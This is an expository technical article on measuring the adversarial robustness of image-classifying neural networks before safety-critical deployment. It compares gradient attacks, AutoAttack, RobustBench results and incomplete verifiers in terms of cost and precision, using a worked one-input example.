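# Assessing the robustness of neural networks before deployment in safety-critical systems: cost against precision

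## What does a robustness assessment measure?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Its robustness is its ability to keep giving the correct output when the input changes a little, for example when a camera image picks up noise or a road sign appears at a slightly different angle. Engineers want to assess robustness before they put a network into a car or a medical scanner, because changes too small for a person to notice can make a correct output wrong. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, even when no adversary is involved.

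Assessors can use an attack to search for a change that causes an error, a formal verifier to try to prove that no such change exists, or random sampling to estimate how often changes cause errors. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (Mu and Lim, 2024) says that existing methods tend to be either expensive or imprecise. This is fair, but "expensive" and "imprecise" each cover several different problems, and spending more money solves only some of them.

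### The classifier and its margin

A classifier assigns an input x to one of a fixed list of classes. For each class k the network computes a score z_k(x), and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin is the score of y minus the best other score:

m(x) = z_y(x) − max z_k(x), over all k ≠ y

A positive margin means a correct prediction, and its size is how far the correct class's score exceeds that of its nearest rival. Some papers reverse the sign. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts the correct score from the best rival score and counts a result of zero or more as a successful attack, so a tie is an error. In the notation above, this means that m(x) ≤ 0 is an error. Attacks are designed to lower the margin, verifiers compute a lower bound on it, and sampling uses only its sign.

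### Perturbation sets

No network can withstand every change, since a large enough change turns a picture of a stop sign into a picture of something else. An assessment therefore starts from a perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of an input that the network ought to handle. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes it informally as the set of examples equivalent to the original. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a proof may not reflect the network's real robustness if the set is too small, while a set that is too large contains inputs that a sensible classifier should treat differently.

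The most common perturbation set contains every input within a distance ε of the original. Under the ℓ∞ distance, each pixel may change by up to ε, and all pixels may change at once. Under the ℓ2 distance, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The same ε therefore gives very different sets. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 = 784 greyscale pixels. With ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ limit permits a change of 0.1 in all 784 pixels, whereas the ℓ2 limit permits 0.1 in one pixel or about 0.0036 in all of them. Checking the members one by one is impractical under either distance. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) puts the number of neighbours of a single MNIST image at over 10^200.

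Distance limits suit sensor noise but work poorly for a moving camera. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera shakes on a bumpy road and produces rotated or blurred images. A slight rotation can switch many pixels from black to white, so the rotated image may lie far outside any sensible ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit even though a person sees the same object. The paper models such changes as functional perturbations. A function F with parameters θ transforms the whole image, x′ = F_θ(x), and the perturbation set contains the images produced by every θ in a permitted range, such as every rotation by up to 5 degrees. Adding a small amount to each pixel is a special case.

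Enlarging ε does not solve this. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) studied camera movement, using traffic signs and a runway classifier as examples. They argue that a distance limit large enough to include the shifted views ignores the constraints that define the movement, so it also includes far more images than the movement can produce, and the verifier's bounds become too loose to prove anything. They instead computed the pixel values from the camera's position and orientation. The set of images for a turn of up to 10 degrees then has one parameter instead of one per pixel.

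Someone has to supply the function F. In *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study of a wildfire detector, the sensor's manufacturer provided a formula for blur with four parameters: two spatial offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target. So that the verifier could handle the query, the team trained a network to imitate the formula, joined it to the detector's network and verified the combination. When nobody has a formula for a change, *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* offers a way to learn an approximate set from altered examples.

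### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

A network is worst-case robust at x if m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in S(x), the perturbation set of x. Equivalently, the smallest margin over S(x) is positive. Many works call this adversarial robustness. A single point in S(x) with m(x′) ≤ 0 makes the network fail this definition at x, however unlikely that point is to occur.

Probabilistic robustness takes likelihood into account. Choose a distribution over S(x), and let p(x) be the probability that a perturbation drawn from it causes an error:

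p(x) = P( m(x′) ≤ 0 )

The network is probabilistically robust at x, with tolerance κ, if p(x) ≤ κ. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed an early version for settings without an attacker, where only inputs likely to arise in the real world matter. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend treat probabilistic and worst-case robustness as equivalent when κ = 0. This is nearly right, but a failure confined to one point of a continuous range has probability zero, so a network can fail the worst-case test and still pass the probabilistic one with κ = 0.

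Published definitions also differ on what counts as an error. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) compares the prediction on x′ with the prediction on x, whereas *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the true class. Under Zhao's definition, a network that misclassifies x and gives the same wrong answer for every x′ is perfectly robust. The margin rules this out because it is defined relative to the true class.

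Zhao's guide sorts assessments into four kinds. The first checks whether a given set of inputs contains an adversarial example, the second measures how far the input can move before one appears, the third finds the perturbation that does the most damage, and the fourth, the only probabilistic one, estimates what share of perturbations cause an error.

### A running example

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the difference visible. It has one input x, nominally 0, which may move anywhere within [−1, 1]. Its margin is

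m = c − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5)

where c is a constant and ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. To the left of 0 both ReLU terms vanish and m = c. Between 0 and 0.5 the margin falls one for one with x. Beyond 0.5 the two terms cancel each other's growth, and the margin stays at c − 0.5.

| x | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
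|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m with c = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| m with c = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With c = 0.6 the smallest margin is 0.1, so the network is worst-case robust and p = 0 under any distribution on the interval. With c = 0.45 the network fails for x above 0.45. These values cover a length of 0.55 in an interval of length 2, so p = 0.275 if every x is equally likely. Zhao's questions have different answers for this second network: an adversarial example exists, the input can move by 0.45 before the margin reaches zero, every x from 0.5 upwards does the greatest damage, and 27.5% of perturbations cause an error.

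An attack on the network with c = 0.45 might return x = 0.7, where the margin is −0.05. This proves that the network is not worst-case robust but doesn't show what share of inputs fail. Every attack on the network with c = 0.6 finds no failures, but a weak attack on a fragile network would also find none. A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. A sound and complete verifier proves the network with c = 0.6 robust and rejects the one with c = 0.45, while a faster, incomplete one may be inconclusive even on the robust network. None of these methods gives the 27.5% failure rate of the network with c = 0.45. Random sampling can estimate it, since 1,000 uniform draws give about 275 failures. With c = 0.6 the same number of draws gives none, from which an assessor can conclude only that failures are probably rare.

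Even a proof depends on rounding when the margin is close to zero. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while the network runs in finite precision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of this annual contest re-run each claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment and keep a separate category for those whose outputs meet the conditions only to within 0.0001. The input x = 0.45 with c = 0.45 is such a case, since its margin is zero in exact arithmetic.

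### From one input to a whole model

The definitions so far concern one input, and a decision about deployment needs a statement about all the inputs that the network will meet. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found no agreed definition of robustness at this level. The usual practice is to take a test set, compute a result for each input and average. For worst-case results the average is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that are worst-case robust. For probabilistic results there are two options: average the probability of a correct prediction, or count the share of inputs with p(x) ≤ κ. Mu and Lim's 2024 paper writes the count as one probability inside another,

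P_x( P( h(x′) ≠ h(x) ) ≤ κ )

where h is the predicted class. The inner probability runs over the perturbations of one input and the outer one over inputs.

The same network can score near 0% or near 100% on a model-wide robustness metric, depending on how robustness is defined. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, which they had trained on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection without any measure to improve robustness. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, was 0.0%. Under uniform random noise of radius 0.03, its average probability of a correct prediction was 97.64%. The attack figure covers all test images, while the noise figure covers only the 94.85% that the network classifies correctly without noise. Counting the remaining images as failures lowers the noise figure only to about 92.6%.

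Even a sound model-wide robustness figure does not measure the safety of the car or scanner that uses the model. Safety is a property of the whole system, as Zhao insists, and depends on redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight, which no test of the network measures.

### Where imprecision comes from

Worst-case robustness is usually too hard to compute exactly, so assessments bound it from above and below. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the network is not robust on any image where the attack succeeds. An incomplete verifier gives a lower bound, because every image it proves robust counts towards robust accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 images, the attack succeeds on 40 (including those the network misclassifies without an attack) and the verifier proves 35 robust. Robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, with 25 images undecided. In practice the gap is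 often substantial, according to Mu and Lim (2025). A stronger attack or a slower, more precise verifier can narrow it.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the safe radius, but the prediction can still be correct for some larger perturbations. In the running example with c = 0.45, an attack that finds x = 0.6 shows that the safe radius is below 0.6, yet the prediction is correct at x = −0.8, which lies further out. This contradicts the survey by Wang, Ai and colleagues, which states that once an attack has succeeded at some distance, every perturbation at or beyond that distance causes an error.

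Sampling adds a separate source of error. Two assessors who each draw 1,000 values of x for the network with c = 0.45 will get different counts, typically within about 14 of 275. For the same reason, no finite sample can establish p(x) ≤ κ with certainty. A statistical test can establish it only with confidence 1 − α, where the error level α is the probability that the test reaches the wrong conclusion. Mu and Lim (2025) object that someone must then choose and justify a second parameter in addition to κ. More draws reduce the error, but the number needed depends on how small κ is.

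More computation cannot correct a mismatch between the tested perturbations and the real ones. Suppose that the real density of x in the running example peaks at 0 and falls linearly to zero at −1 and 1. The network with c = 0.45 then fails on 15.1% of inputs, so an estimate of 27.5%, even if exact for the tested distribution, is almost twice the real failure rate. The distribution also matters for real networks. For the ResNet-18 above, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured an average probability of a correct prediction of 47.07% under uniform noise of radius 0.12 and 30.6% under Gaussian noise of the same radius.

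Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe that the true distribution is rarely known, and that the uniform and Gaussian distributions used in the literature are only illustrations. They propose reporting the lowest probability of a correct prediction over a family of admissible distributions. They prove that this value lies between the worst-case and the ordinary probabilistic value, and that it drops to the worst-case value if the family is unrestricted. In the running example with c = 0.45, it would drop to zero, because an unrestricted family includes a distribution that always picks x = 0.7. Worst-case methods do not require choosing a distribution, but they still depend on the perturbation set, so a proof for pixel noise does not cover rotation.

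### What an assessment costs

The basic unit of computation for attacks and sampling is the forward pass, one evaluation of the network on one input. Drawing a thousand samples around each of the 10,000 MNIST test images takes ten million forward passes. Attacks that follow gradients (the rates at which the margin changes with each pixel) also require a backward computation at every step.

Verifiers also need solver time and memory. VNN-COMP, for example, allows six hours for a whole benchmark, such as 100 inputs at 3.6 minutes each, and a tool that runs out of time on an input scores nothing for it. The machines have 61 to 256 GB of main memory, and those with a graphics processor have another 16 or 24 GB on the card. Several entrants need a commercial licence for the optimiser Gurobi or MATLAB.

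Verifiers need access to the network's weights, and so do attacks that compute gradients directly. An assessor does not always have this access, for example when a supplier delivers the network as a sealed component. The sampling method of Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend needs only the network's outputs. Zhao's guide lists estimators of both kinds, including one that uses gradients to reach an estimate with far less computation.

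Expert labour is the hardest item to quantify. The blur model in *veriFIRE* required a manufacturer's formula and a separately trained network, and it covered one kind of perturbation in one sensor. *NNV3* (2026) gives the usual ranking of methods, with probabilistic verification midway between exact methods, which give guarantees but scale poorly, and testing, which scales but guarantees nothing. This ranking is reasonable for computation, but a probabilistic assessment can require the most expert labour, since it needs a justified distribution as well as the perturbation set that every method requires.

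## What does it show when an attack finds nothing?

When an attack fails on an input, either the perturbation set contains no error or it contains one that the search missed. Which is more likely depends on how the attack searches.

### How a gradient attack searches

An attack needs a loss L(x), a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct class. The simplest choice is the negative of the margin, L = −m. The gradient ∇L has one entry per pixel, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each entry:

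x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Pixels with a positive gradient entry become brighter by ε, those with a negative entry become darker by ε, and those with a zero entry stay the same. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) explains that, for an attacker who knows only the gradient, this is the change within an ℓ∞ limit most likely to cause an error. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and checking whether the prediction has changed takes a second forward pass.

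The gradient describes the network accurately only near x, so a single step of size ε can go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{k+1} = P( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

Here η is the step size, and P moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, P clips each pixel's change to the range [−ε, ε]. The search starts at the original input or at a random point in the set, and the attacker can restart it from other random points. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so 100 steps with five restarts take about 500 of each per input.

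### The same result for a robust and a fragile network

The running example shows how this search can fail. With c = 0.45, the loss −m rises only between x = 0 and x = 0.5 and is flat elsewhere. At exactly x = 0 the slope is undefined, and common software sets it to 0. An attack that starts at 0 or below therefore has a zero gradient and never moves, however many steps it takes.

An attack that starts at x = 0.2 with η = 0.1 moves to 0.3, 0.4 and then 0.5, where the margin is −0.05 and the attack succeeds. Half of all uniformly random starts in [−1, 1] are positive, and each of these succeeds if the steps are large enough or numerous enough. With such steps, one start misses the failures half the time, and ten independent starts all miss them about once in a thousand attempts. An attack can also fail from a positive start if its steps are too small. For example, 20 steps of 0.01 from x =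 0.1 end at 0.3, where the margin is still 0.15.

Setting c = 0.6 does not change the gradients, because c is a constant. An attack that starts from x = 0 therefore gives the same result for a robust network and for one that fails on 27.5% of its inputs. Inputs still count as robust when the search misses their failures, so an attack score is only an upper bound on the share of inputs that are robust.

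Random search would do well on this example, where failures are common, but it does much worse on images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 that withstood nearly all random noise of small radius, yet failed on every image under AutoAttack, which relies largely on gradients.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. For example, a network that rounds its inputs has zero gradients almost everywhere, and a network with random components has gradients that change from run to run.

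Masking can also come from arithmetic. Many attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes and margin m equals log(1 + e^(−m)). Its gradient is 1/(1 + e^m) times the gradient of −m. Multiplying all the scores in the running example by 1,000 changes no prediction, but at x = 0.1 it raises the margin from 0.35 to 350. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) falls to about 10^(−152), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD stops at a point from which it would otherwise have succeeded.

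In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published CIFAR-10 network in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD became effective once they divided the network's scores by a constant. They also proposed a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The choice of loss can decide the result. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under their cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the DLR version.

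### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that did not depend on the user's choice of loss, step size or starting point. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
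2. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes, for 100 steps each.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, again with nine target classes and 100 steps each.
4. Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Testing such an image takes at least 6,900 forward and 1,900 backward passes. Later attacks skip images on which an earlier one succeeded, so fragile networks are quicker to test.

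Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight, although some developers had used only part of the test set. For the other network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the developers' own, which they had obtained using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

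The table lists some of these cases and later ones in which AutoAttack itself missed failures. All figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Earlier figure | Later figure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% | AutoAttack replaced the developers' tests |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% | AutoAttack replaced the developers' tests |
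| Replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 31.4% | 0.00% | AutoAttack replaced the developers' tests |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 7.40% | AutoAttack, then more restarts of Square Attack |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples found on the original network, added to AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with an approximate backward pass |

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's output jump as the input changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for the images that the network classified correctly, so an assessor who used only FAB would have measured accuracy under attack as 79.28%. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with one loss and 32.34% with the other. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

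### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It fixes the perturbation set for each dataset, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet images. Separate leaderboards cover natural corruptions. The organisers run the tests themselves and also accept results from outsiders whose attacks are more successful. They exclude networks that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because no standard attack tests these reliably.

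These rules allow the k-winners-take-all network. The organisers noticed that Square Attack did much better on it than the gradient attacks, so they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and the network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy to more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved.

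The extra restarts are a simple adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence. Others need more insight. MeanSparse takes a trained network and suppresses small deviations of its internal values from their means. To attack it, evaluators replaced part of the backward pass with an approximation that gave usable gradients. The neural ODE defence adds a block based on differential equations to an existing network. To attack this one, they found adversarial examples on the original network and tried them on the defended one.

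Both defences now score lower than the networks they extend. MeanSparse's base network scores 73.71% by itself. Adding MeanSparse raised the score by 1.57 points under AutoAttack, but lowers it by 0.61 under the adaptive attack. The neural ODE defence scores 64.20%, compared with 66.56% for its base network. These figures are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that the additions do harm, but they no longer show the improvement that AutoAttack had suggested.

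The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the skill of the person who designs it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which new adaptive attacks broke several defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. A widely used checklist from 2019, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises, recommends adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and a check that each attack has converged. This advice is sensible, but Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow it could still overstate robustness.

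### Where the leading scores stand

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked a WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network from 2024, first on CIFAR-10. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Its developers used adversarial training, in which the network learns from examples that an attack generates during training, and added 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the leading network scores 42.66% under attack.

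Which model ranks as the most robust depends on the attack used to score it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse the most robust model on CIFAR-10, based on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. RobustBench ranks models by their score under the best known attack, which puts MeanSparse second. The same happens on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse's score falls from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under the best known attack, just below the leader's.

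Bunzel mainly examines how much ordinary accuracy is lost in gaining this robustness. He compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with conventionally trained ones of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust networks were on average 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered images. For ImageNet, he reports a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 46.69% over 30 networks, with the limit set to half that used for CIFAR.

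### Why rankings change with the attack

Croce and Hein's data show a much larger reversal. Under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the adversarial interpolation network keeps 71.40% accuracy and a network trained with extra unlabelled images keeps 61.74%. Under the full AutoAttack, the interpolation network falls to 36.45%, while the other falls only to 59.53%. A buyer who relied on Auto-PGD alone would have chosen the far more fragile network.

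The risk is greatest when the evaluation repeats the attack from training. Adversarial training adjusts a network to resist the points that one attack finds. This can make the network more robust, or it can change the network's gradients so that the attack ends up at harmless points. Evaluators cannot distinguish these two outcomes by running the same attack again.

In 2016, Bastani and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples from an existing attack, and under that attack it looked more robust than before. The improvement disappeared when they measured it with their own method, which finds the nearest adversarial example within the region around an input where the network is linear. A second network, retrained on examples from their method, did better under both tests.

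The effect still occurs with newer training methods. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares CIFAR-100 networks trained with ten-step PGD to networks trained with a one-step attack, a variant of FGSM that adds noise first. Under AutoAttack, the one-step networks are only slightly less accurate at the three smaller perturbation limits, with 10.30% against 10.93% at the third. At the largest limit, their accuracy drops to 0.00%, while the PGD networks keep 4.13%. One-step training is tempting because it takes much less computation, but robustness at one perturbation limit is weak evidence of robustness at the next.

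Before a deployment decision, the assessor should know which attack the developers trained the network against, and also test it with attacks that work differently. A published robustness ranking is almost meaningless if it doesn't name the attack used.

### What a run costs and what it buys

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues timed full AutoAttack runs on a single Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor. A WideResNet-28-10 with a robust accuracy of 62.82% took 11.8 hours on CIFAR-10, or about four seconds per test image. A smaller and less robust ResNet-18 took 1.6 hours for 5,000 ImageNet images. Repeating the runs with different random seeds changed the scores by about 0.02 points. The test is therefore repeatable, but it can still miss the same failures every time.

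Attacks that use much less computation often give nearly the same score. The same team ran Auto-PGD with three target classes and 20 steps each, 60 steps in all, and came within 0.5 points of the full evaluation on average. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacked only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, with a reduced set of attacks, and got scores about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. Networks with random components need more computation. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at every step.

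Extra computation adds little precision for a conventional network with adversarial training. On the leaderboard, additional attacks lowered the scores of several such networks by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. The large errors came from defences that disturbed the gradients. Correcting those errors required a different kind of attack, and often someone who understood the defence. So if AutoAttack finds nothing, that is fairly good evidence that a conventional network is robust, but weak evidence that an unusual one is.

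Attacks are still the sensible place to start. They run on networks far too large for exact verification, and Square Attack needs only the network's output scores, so an assessor can use it on a sealed component. When an attack succeeds, one forward pass on the altered input is enough to confirm the error, though such an input may never occur in use. Engineers can then study the input or add it to the training data.

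The upper bound can also be very tight. RobustBench lists a small network trained to be easy to verify. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and a formal proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. Without the proof, the attack score could not have established how tight the bound was. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about half the accuracy of the leading networks.

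## How much precision do fast proofs lose?

To raise the lower bound on robust accuracy, an incomplete verifier computes a number B that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in S(x). If B is positive, the network is worst-case robust at x. If B is zero or negative, x stays undecided, because the true smallest margin may be well above B.

The verifier computes B layer by layer. It starts with the permitted range of each pixel, finds a region that contains every possible output of the first layer, passes that region through the second layer, and so on. The regions need simple shapes to keep the computation fast. A simple shape usually also contains combinations of values that the network can never produce, and these make B too low.

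### Interval bounds

The simplest region is a box, which gives every value its own interval. Suppose that a layer computes Wx + d, and that its inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r. Its outputs then have midpoints μ′ and half-widths r′:

μ′ = Wμ + d

r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This method, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses two matrix multiplications per layer instead of one, so bounding the margin over the whole perturbation set takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

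In the running example with c = 0.6, let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5), so that m = 0.6 − a + b. Since x lies in [−1, 1], a lies in [0, 1] and b in [0, 0.5]. The lowest margin in this box has a = 1 and b = 0:

m ≥ 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4

The true minimum is 0.1, so the method leaves a robust input undecided. The values a = 1 and b = 0 cannot occur together, because the first requires x = 1 and the second requires x to be at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x. This loss can occur even without a ReLU. For example, x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2.

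### The triangle relaxation

A verifier can preserve part of this link by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Let t be the value that enters a ReLU, with l ≤ t ≤ u. If l ≥ 0 the output is always t, and if u ≤ 0 it is always 0. Such a neuron is stable and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the triangle relaxation permits any output y that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

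These three lines enclose the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

Both neurons in the running example are unstable. The relaxation gives a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, and it requires b to be at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. The margin therefore satisfies

m ≥ 0.6 − (0.5x + 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.5)

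The right-hand side is lowest at x = 0.5, where it equals −0.15. This is better than −0.4 but still proves nothing.

Both neurons now depend on the same x, but the relaxation allows any point in each neuron's triangle, independently of the other neuron. At x = 0.5 it allows a = 0.75, although the true value is 0.5. The point (0.5, 0.75) lies three quarters of the way along the line from the true point for x = −1 to the true point for x = 1. Mixing the values of b at those two inputs in the same proportions would give b = 0.375, but the relaxation allows a = 0.75 together with b = 0.

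With c = 0.45, the interval bound is −0.55 and the triangle bound is −0.3, so either kind of verifier answers "unknown" both for the robust network and for the one that fails on 27.5% of its inputs. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Globe* that relaxation methods do not show how far their bound lies below the true minimum. They propose also computing a close upper bound on that minimum, so that the assessor can see the gap.

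### Faster linear bounds

Finding the lowest point allowed by all the triangles requires a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Faster methods replace the two lower lines with a single one, y ≥ s·t, where the slope s is between 0 and 1. The verifier can then substitute these bounds backwards through the network until it has a linear function of the pixels, w·x + q, that never exceeds the margin. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the lowest value of this function around the original input x₀ is

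w·x₀ + q − ε · Σ|w_i|

Such a verifier needs no optimisation software, but it needs l and u for every neuron. Each layer's bounds require a substitution through all the earlier layers, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers, according to Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

The bound depends heavily on s, the slope of the lower line for the second neuron. In the running example, the bound is 0.1 − 0.5s − |s − 0.5|. Two early methods, Fast-Lin and DeepZ, make the lower line parallel to the upper one, so s = 0.25 and the bound is −0.275. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope that fits each ReLU best, which in this example is s = 0. They usually give tighter bounds than the early methods, but here they give −0.4, no better than intervals. The best slope for the margin is s =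 0.5, which gives −0.15 and matches the linear program. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by following the gradient of the final bound, so it takes many passes instead of one.

Assessors who check many related perturbation sets around one image can sometimes reuse earlier proofs. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that store a box at an intermediate layer once they have proved that everything in it leads to the correct class. If the box for a later query fits inside the stored one, that query needs no further proof. This works poorly when different queries make different neurons unstable, because a stored box large enough for all of them is usually too loose to verify. The paper's improved version ran on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method.

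### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of fast verifiers shares a limit. If a verifier relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the bounds on that neuron's own input, it cannot do better than the triangle relaxation with the best obtainable l and u for every neuron. Verifiers that work with the dual problem, a standard way to get lower bounds in optimisation, have the same limit. In the running example the limit is −0.15, so no verifier in this family can prove the network robust.

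The limit would matter little if it were close to the true robustness of real networks. To check whether it is, Salman and colleagues solved linear programs for the lower and upper bound of every neuron, using a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives some of their MNIST results, converted from error rates to robust accuracy, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

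| Training | ℓ∞ limit | Proved by fast linear bounds | Proved by the best relaxation in the family | Withstands PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 79.63% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 84.14% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 86.61% |

For the first two networks, the enormous extra computation raised the proved share by about ten points and still left about 45% of images undecided. Missed attacks explain only part of the undecided share. An exact solver with a time limit of one hour proved the adversarially trained network robust on 65.63% of images. Therefore, the network is robust on at least 27% of the test images for which no verifier in the family can prove it.

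For ten images from each dataset, the team also compared the smallest successful attack with the largest perturbation limit that the verifiers could prove safe. The attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the limit for the ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, and 1.5 to 2 times as large on CIFAR-10. The running example with c = 0.6 behaves similarly. Intervals prove it robust only when x stays less than 0.6 from zero, and the triangle relaxation extends this to 0.7, although no x causes an error at any distance.

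These networks are tiny by current standards, so the 45-point gap may not hold for larger ones. But the limit is a theorem, so it applies to networks of any size.

### Ways past the barrier

One remedy is to relax the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, as Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020) do in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. Their constraints involve the individual inputs to the sum as well as its total. Their method verified significantly more inputs than comparable algorithms, with a modest increase in computation. It would not help in the running example, because each neuron there has only one input.

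Multi-neuron constraints restore the missing link between neurons by covering the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in a layer jointly. In the running example, a − b never exceeds 0.5, because both neurons grow at the same rate once x passes 0.5. Adding a − b ≤ 0.5 to the triangles gives the exact bound, m ≥ 0.1. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses constraints of this type.

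The difficulty is the number of possible constraints. A layer with 200 unstable neurons has 19,900 pairs, before counting larger groups. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore proposes using multi-neuron bounds only for a small subset of neurons, chosen by a heuristic, and single-neuron bounds for the rest. This seems sensible, but its value depends on whether the heuristic picks neurons for which multi-neuron bounds improve precision.

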